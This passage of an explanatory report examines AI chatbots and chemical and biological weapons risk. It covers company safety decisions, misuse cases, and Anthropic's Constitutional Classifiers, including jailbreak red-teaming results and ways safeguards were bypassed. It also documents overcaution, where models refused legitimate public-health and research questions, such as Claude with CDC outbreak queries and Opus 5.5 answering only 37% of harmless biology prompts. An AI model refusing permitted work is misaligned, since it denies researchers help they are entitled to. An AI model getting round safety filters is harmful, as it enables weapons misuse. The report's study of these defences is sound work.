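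The Journal also questioned OpenAI's assessment of GPT-5, which the company had flagged as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. According to The Decoder, employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, yet OpenAI lowered the model's risk rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers.

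That concern was legitimate. Digi.no reports that Claude refused some questions from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention earlier in 2026, when the agency was tracing a virus outbreak on a cruise ship. Public health staff lose time when a filter blocks their questions, and in an outbreak that time may matter. But the concern does not clearly justify a lower risk rating, because the rating is supposed to describe what a model can do, and the harm from refusals affects only what the company should do about it.

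### When a company should call the police

OpenAI had no legal duty to report the users. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) explains that no federal law requires AI companies to restrict or report questions about making weapons. California's incident rules were not yet in force in summer 2025, and they apply to CBRN misuse only once harm has occurred.

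Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in Congress in May 2026 that would require companies to report evidence of dangerous threats, according to Digi.no. CybersecAsia reports that the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, including CBRN threats. In the most serious cases, congressional leaders would have to be told within 48 hours.

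A duty to report would take some of these decisions away from companies, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a threat. Novelists, students and worried parents also ask about poisons. If companies had to report all of these questions, police would receive many harmless cases and might miss the few dangerous ones. The user who asked about ricin and then wrote about killing their parents is a much easier case, because the intention was explicit. A narrow duty to report users who both request a weapon and state an intention to harm someone would cover that case without requiring companies to report every question about toxicology.

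OpenAI now appears to make referrals to law enforcement regularly. According to Bot Mutiny, the company said it made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, and it announced new limits on what ChatGPT says about violence and weapons. It is unclear how many of the referrals concerned chemical or biological weapons, or whether any prevented an attack.

### Accounts that Anthropic banned

Anthropic's September report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The biological part has five case studies of research on bird flu, orthopoxviruses (the family that includes smallpox), toxins and other subjects. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with government authorities and other AI companies. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* points out that the company does not accuse the researchers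 of intending harm. The bans show that Anthropic considered the work too dangerous to support, but they don't establish that anyone was trying to make a weapon.

In one case, a researcher asked Claude for help writing a grant application to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, so that it spread more easily and evaded immunity. Such work can contribute to vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. Claude's safeguards blocked the request. Anthropic then discovered that the request had come through an outside platform that automatically sent refused requests to another AI model. Anthropic's block was therefore useful only if the other model's developer blocked the request too.

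Anthropic had designed its older safeguards mostly with novices in mind, but the people in these cases were not novices. It says tests clearly showed that models such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It can no longer give that assurance for its current models. ABC7 Chicago's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that the company has therefore restricted a wide range of biology questions in newer models such as Claude Fable 5. None of the biological cases involved a Fable or Mythos model.

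A case outside CBRN gives better evidence that a chatbot affected someone's work. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, since members returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

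The Yemen group already had hardware and some expertise, and Claude did skilled work that they would otherwise have needed people to do. This changed what they could attempt, even though the test appears to have failed. A chatbot can also deliver finished software, whereas in chemistry or biology a person would still have to turn its answer into a substance. The group had also built simulation tools that would keep working without Claude, so Anthropic's ban couldn't undo all the help Claude had given.

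Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual, so they don't show how common such misuse is. They also include only activity that the company detected. A person who used an open-weight model at home would not appear in any company's report.

### Chatbots in criminal cases

Court cases can sometimes fill gaps in company reports, because police may have a suspect's devices, purchases and messages as well as the conversations. But finding a chatbot on a suspect's device doesn't mean it helped with the weapon. An Ohio man pleaded guilty after sending threatening letters, nearly 50 of them containing white powder that he presented as poison and sometimes called ricin (The Washington Times, 2026). His devices showed that he had discussed the letters with ChatGPT. According to Townhall, he asked what charges and sentence he could face and what to expect in federal prison. The powder was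 a hoax, so there was no toxin for a chatbot to help with.

Even when a chatbot's advice works, the attacker may have been able to find it elsewhere. Pearl recounts a report that members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram asked a chatbot about modifying motorcycles, practised on them at length and then used them in a successful attack. If the report is accurate, the chatbot gave usable advice, but Pearl suspects that a reputable book about motorcycles would have worked just as well.

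The ricin case in the Indian state of Gujarat comes closest to the CBRN plots that governments fear. In May 2026, India's National Investigation Agency charged the doctor and two other men with planning a mass poisoning in public places, ThePrint reported. The agency links all three to the Islamic State. No court has yet tested the allegations, as IBTimes UK's *Bio-Terror Alert* notes.

A lead investigator told the New York Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI responded that, judging by public reports, he had looked for information already available online. Google said it didn't know enough about the case to comment.

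The doctor also followed detailed instructions from a handler, according to Indago's threat assessment *Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025). If ChatGPT had refused every question, he would still have had the handler, search engines and his medical education. He had not isolated the toxin when the police arrested him, even with all of these and the chatbot.

The chatbot therefore probably made little difference, but the record is incomplete. A handler may be slow to reply or may not know the answer, and one useful correction could help a plotter who is stuck. If prosecutors introduce the conversations as evidence at trial, the transcripts could show whether ChatGPT refused any of the doctor's questions and whether its answers were correct. Comparing the dates of the conversations with those of his purchases and his messages to the handler could show whether he acted on anything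 that only the chatbot had told him.

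## What several layers of safeguards add

All four companies whose chatbots the GAO tested say they use several layers of security, but the investigators still finished their attack plans. Extra layers can still stop much of what refusal training misses, as long as they don't all fail on the same requests. Some of the most detailed public evidence comes from two papers on Constitutional Classifiers, a system Anthropic built to keep Claude from giving out information about CBRN weapons.

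### From written rules to a trained filter

Constitutional Classifiers screen the conversations of a chatbot already trained to refuse harmful requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and what to block. For example, the rules for chemical weapons allow explanations of high-school chemistry and common medications but prohibit help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

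Anthropic trains its classifiers on labelled examples generated by a language model without refusal training. For each rule, this model writes requests that the rule covers, followed by harmful and harmless answers. The researchers then translate, paraphrase or otherwise vary the examples, so that the classifiers are trained on the same aim in many wordings. This should make them less dependent on particular words than refusal training appears to be.

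Adding training examples based on the rules about harmless subjects made the classifiers more than 40% more robust, probably because they learned to tell ordinary chemistry from dangerous chemistry. Anthropic can also change the rules and retrain the classifiers without retraining Claude.

The first version has one classifier for requests and another for answers. The answer classifier works while the chatbot is still writing. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful:

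p(*y* = 1 | *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ)

Here *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are the tokens so far, and *y* = 1 means that the whole answer is harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer. A lower threshold stops harmful answers sooner but interrupts more harmless ones.

### How the first version did in tests

Anthropic began by paying outsiders to attack a prototype. About 183 people actively took part, and the company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a field. To earn the full amount, a tester had to get detailed answers to ten CBRN questions. Universal jailbreaks are the main worry because making a weapon takes many steps, and someone who has to find a new way past the filter at each step will probably get stuck.

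In more than 3,000 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all ten questions. The most successful tester got such answers to no more than six. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed, but only because a software fault kept sending text to the user after the classifier had flagged it. The prototype was far too strict for public use, since it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

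The researchers then built a more practical version for chemical weapons and tested it on automatically generated attacks. Claude alone blocked 14% of them, and Claude with the classifiers blocked more than 95%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was too few to be statistically significant. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost.

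The 95% figure doesn't measure how well the system would hold up against a person who learns from each failure. Anthropic tested this in February 2025 by putting a guarded version of Claude online for a week with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to the company's summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people got past at least one question, and together they spent about 3,700 hours trying. The system held for five days, after which four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

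The participants had some help that a real attacker would lack. An automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas an attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in a real product it could fix weaknesses as they appeared.

### Why layers have to fail for different reasons

An invented example shows how much the overlap between layers matters. Suppose people send 1,000 harmful requests. Refusal training misses 10% of them, or 100, and a classifier working alone would miss 5%, or 50. The share that gets past both is:

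share that refusal training misses × share of those that the classifier also misses

If refusal training and the classifier fail independently, the classifier misses 5% of the 100 requests that got past refusal training, so five of the 1,000 requests get through, or 0.5%. But if all 50 of the classifier's misses are among those 100, then 50 requests get through, or 5%. That is ten times as many, even though the classifier is equally accurate in both cases. A company that tested each layer separately and multiplied the failure rates would report 0.5% either way.

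Layers of safeguards are likely to miss some of the same requests when they check the same text and were trained on similar examples. If refusal training and a request classifier both rely on familiar warning signs, a rewording that lacks those signs can get past both. A classifier that checks the answer can still recognise the dangerous information, because a useful answer normally has to contain it even if the request looks harmless.

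Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer added, using a sample of their testers' prompts. Without safeguards, 16% of the prompts produced an answer detailed enough to count as harmful. The rate was probably this low because testers had often changed their questions so much that the answers no longer contained the information they wanted. Refusal training reduced the rate to 14%, adding the request classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the answer classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The answer classifier stopped three-quarters of the harmful answers that got past the other layers. Refusal training looks weaker here than it would against plain requests, because the testers wrote their prompts to get around it.

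One layer of safeguards can hide a fault in another. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), a version with the classifiers switched off refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. Versions with the full safeguards blocked every request, so a test of the finished product would have missed the problem. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

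Small improvements also add up when a person needs many answers. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process in which every step must succeed. They assume that a fully detailed answer gives a 95% chance of completing a step and a partial one gives a 50% chance. Based on their best tester, they assume that someone facing the classifiers gets a full answer 60% of the time and a partial one otherwise. The chance of completing a step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77%.

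Over ten steps, the chance of success would be about 60% without the classifiers (0.95¹⁰) and 7% with them (0.77¹⁰). For a 50-step process, the researchers estimate that the classifiers would reduce the chance of success about 100,000-fold, though they stress that their mathematical model is only an illustration. The real reduction could be much smaller, since people can ask again after a poor answer, and a universal jailbreak would help them at every step.

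### A cheaper version in 2026

An answer can look harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the rest of the conversation. This made the system more robust but required 50% more computation, so they looked for a first check that used less.

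Anthropic settled on a probe, a small calculation on the numbers that pass through Claude's network while it writes. GPT-5.6's activation monitoring works on the same principle, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) discusses similar arrangements, in which a check that needs little compute handles most traffic and passes doubtful cases to one that needs more. In a month-long trial on live Claude traffic, Anthropic's probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier. The system then combined the two scores and flagged 0.05% of all traffic, so more than 99% of the exchanges sent to the classifier were not flagged.

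The probe and the classifier also tend to make different mistakes, probably because the probe uses Claude's internal activity while the classifier uses the text. Their scores on attempted attacks agreed less closely than those of two ordinary classifiers, even though all of them were trained on the same kind of examples. As expected for layers that make different mistakes, combining the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. It also used less computation.

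The table compares four designs. A serious weakness is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions.

| Design | Serious weaknesses found | Test queries | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
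| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the original.

The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts of serious weaknesses are so small. If the final design were no better than the first, testers would find about four in 198,000 queries on average, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time.

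Anthropic also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues found that their own implementation of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic. Compared with that figure, the reduction is about a third.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing. But experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the design with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

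### How much harder attacks have become

AISI tests leading AI companies' safeguards by trying to bypass them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI said it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, and that the jailbroken systems gave prohibited information almost as accurate as an unprotected model's.

The safeguards on some systems have become much harder to defeat. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed about ten minutes to get past the older model's safeguards with a publicly known method. The newer model took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new method. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

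Seven hours is still less than a day's work for one expert. Once someone shares a method, other people can use it without repeating the work, so the protection also depends on how quickly the company notices and fixes the weakness. The comparison covers only two models in one of the best-defended subjects, and it measures only whether a model complied.

AISI found much less progress for other subjects, other developers and open-weight models. Basic, widely available attacks still worked on some recent systems. More capable models were not generally better protected. In data from a public competition, differences in scientific ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attacks. AISI concludes that protection depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into it, so safeguards won't necessarily improve as models do.

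### Accounts and materials

Account monitoring takes advantage of the many failed attempts that usually come before a successful one. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of a person's harmful requests. A single request has a 10% chance of getting past it, but if its misses are independent, the chance of sending five requests without a flag is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

This calculation fails if the person already has a universal jailbreak, because all five requests might then get past the classifier. But developing a universal jailbreak normally produces many flags. Testers made about 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's final system to find one serious weakness, which would give a company watching their accounts many chances to intervene. An attacker could be harder to detect if they spread the attempts across several accounts or used somebody else's jailbreak. Companies can also largely decide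 for themselves how to respond to flags. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic acted voluntarily in the five biological cases it disclosed in September.

Controls on materials such as chemical precursors and plutonium can still work after every check on the chatbot has failed. In biology, companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences.

AI may weaken that screening too. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored 69.8% on SecureBio's test of evading commercial screening software. A person who got past a chatbot's filters could ask it for help evading the DNA supplier's checks, so a failure of the filters could make the screening more likely to fail.

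### What filters cost researchers

A refusal rate averaged over all traffic understates the effect on scientists, because most conversations have nothing to do with chemistry or biology. The first Constitutional Classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of general traffic, but an extra 3.4% of ordinary users' harmless questions about chemistry. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general exam and 26% of those in a graduate-level test. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

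Refusal of harmless requests was still a problem in late 2026. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, wrote 542 biology prompts to test whether models refuse the right things. The prompts cover three levels of risk: topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, riskier research that verified scientists should be able to discuss, and biology that should be open to everyone. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that in late October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the risky prompts but answered only 37% of the harmless ones. A week later it answered 57% of the harmless prompts, while its refusals of risky ones hardly changed.

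Some of the harmless prompts were written to come close to dangerous subjects, so the set is harder to judge than a typical student's questions. The improvement still suggests that much of the earlier blocking was not needed for safety.

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on a researcher's blog, bede.im, compares several models' responses to a question about a method for preparing patient samples for genetic analysis. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while an older Claude model and four open-weight models answered. The author's colleague, a molecular biologist, rated the best open-weight answers above the older Claude model's. The comparison used one question and one expert grader, but it shows how a refusal can send a legitimate researcher to a model with fewer safeguards.

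Verified access is meant to reduce this problem by giving approved scientists a less restricted model. Anthropic does this with Mythos. OpenAI has extended access to GPT-Rosalind, a life-science model, to vetted developers and US government partners who work on biological defence and public health (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, May 2026). A newer version also uses "trust-based access" (*GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum*, 2026).

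Checking who someone is doesn't reveal what they intend to do, and an approved scientist could misuse the model or lose control of their account. Model-level refusals and account monitoring therefore remain useful for approved users, although they should interfere less with ordinary work. Verification may also be harder for small laboratories, independent researchers and people in countries where the company has few contacts.

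Controlled access is also less effective if people can rebuild the tool elsewhere. SecureBio asked models to recreate specialised biological AI tools from published papers. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards reached between 78% and 107% of the published results, depending on the task. A developer who withholds such a tool but publishes a detailed description may delay misuse less than expected.

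### Uneven protection between developers

A determined person can look for the chatbot with the weakest safeguards. If nine companies blocked every harmful request and a tenth blocked none, the average block rate would be 90%, but someone who tried all ten would still get an answer.

The refusal rates that a company publishes at launch can go out of date in either direction. In SecureBio's tracking, Grok 4.7 answered nearly all of the harmless biology prompts, and its refusals of risky ones fell from 88.5% in early October 2026 to about 80% a month later. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on risky prompts rose from 46% to 74% between two earlier tests, apparently because Google had added or tightened a classifier.

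Safeguards are much rarer in specialised biological models, such as those that design proteins. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found some kind of safeguard in 95% of leading language models but in only 1.4% of other notable biological models. Many of these tools may pose little danger, so the gap doesn't measure risk directly. But protecting chatbots still leaves much of biological AI without safeguards.

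### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers can also remove dangerous texts before they train a model, so that it has less to reveal if other safeguards fail. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried this at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to find and remove harmful information about CBRN weapons, then trained new models from scratch. Filtering cut the models' lead over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by a third and left their useful abilities intact. In a hypothetical case where guessing scored 25% and an unfiltered model scored 55%, the filtered model would score 45%.

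A one-third reduction leaves much of the knowledge in place. A model may learn it from texts that the filter missed or work it out from harmless science. Sharma and colleagues add that filtering is inflexible. A company can update a classifier fairly quickly if a new danger emerges, but filtering the training data again means training a new model.

Filtering is more valuable for open-weight models because users can't simply switch it off. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by AISI, the University of Oxford and the open-model laboratory EleutherAI, removed material about biological threats from the training data. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material. People could typically undo earlier protections within a few hundred steps. EleutherAI reports that the models kept most of their general performance, even though the filter also removed a lot of harmless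 text.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them. A model with a search engine might find the missing facts itself, so this kind of filtering protects less as models get better at research.

Filtering training data may also be less durable in specialised models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Removing viral proteins made them worse at tasks involving viruses but not at other tasks. But in a summary of the research, AISI calls the protection "not necessarily durable" against further training. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters people who want to misuse an open model, but doesn't stop them outright. Retraining a model has usually taken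 time and skill, and coding agents may now supply some of that skill.

### The argument over open release

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of the other layers, because, as AISI notes, people can then share and modify the model without oversight.

Releasing a model openly lets scientists adapt it to their own field and lets hospitals use it without sending patient data to an outside company. Independent researchers can examine its internal activity, and some of what they learn helps improve safeguards. Users also depend less on a few companies whose filters may change from week to week.

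Supporters of open release can argue that a model should be judged by how much it adds to existing risks. On this view, publishing the weights changes little if the model's answers are already easy to find or if the user still lacks the materials and practical skill. The Cambridge laboratory trial gives this argument some support, but it used models from mid-2025, and open-weight models have improved since then.

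The comparison also becomes easier to pass with each release unless the baseline is fixed, as in OpenAI's threshold, which uses the tools available in 2021. Each new open model may add little to the one before it while the whole series adds a great deal.

Critics of open release give more weight to the fact that it can't be reversed. A company that finds a serious flaw in a hosted chatbot can block requests or withdraw the model, but the publisher of an open-weight model has to get the decision right before release. There may also be little time to prepare. In 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap may be different in biology and chemistry, but a similar one would mean that safeguards on the best closed models delay wider access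 by only months.

Such a delay can still be useful. AISI calls it an "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments and companies can prepare before dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. The delay achieves much less if they don't use it to prepare, for example by improving the screening of DNA orders.

The disagreement is therefore strongest when it is uncertain whether a model gives meaningful uplift. Openness is easier to defend for models well below that level. In the uncertain cases, a developer could filter the training data, test the model after trying to remove its safeguards, and withhold the weights if the results don't rule out serious uplift. Most open models would be unaffected, but withholding the weights would help only until another developer published a model with similar abilities.
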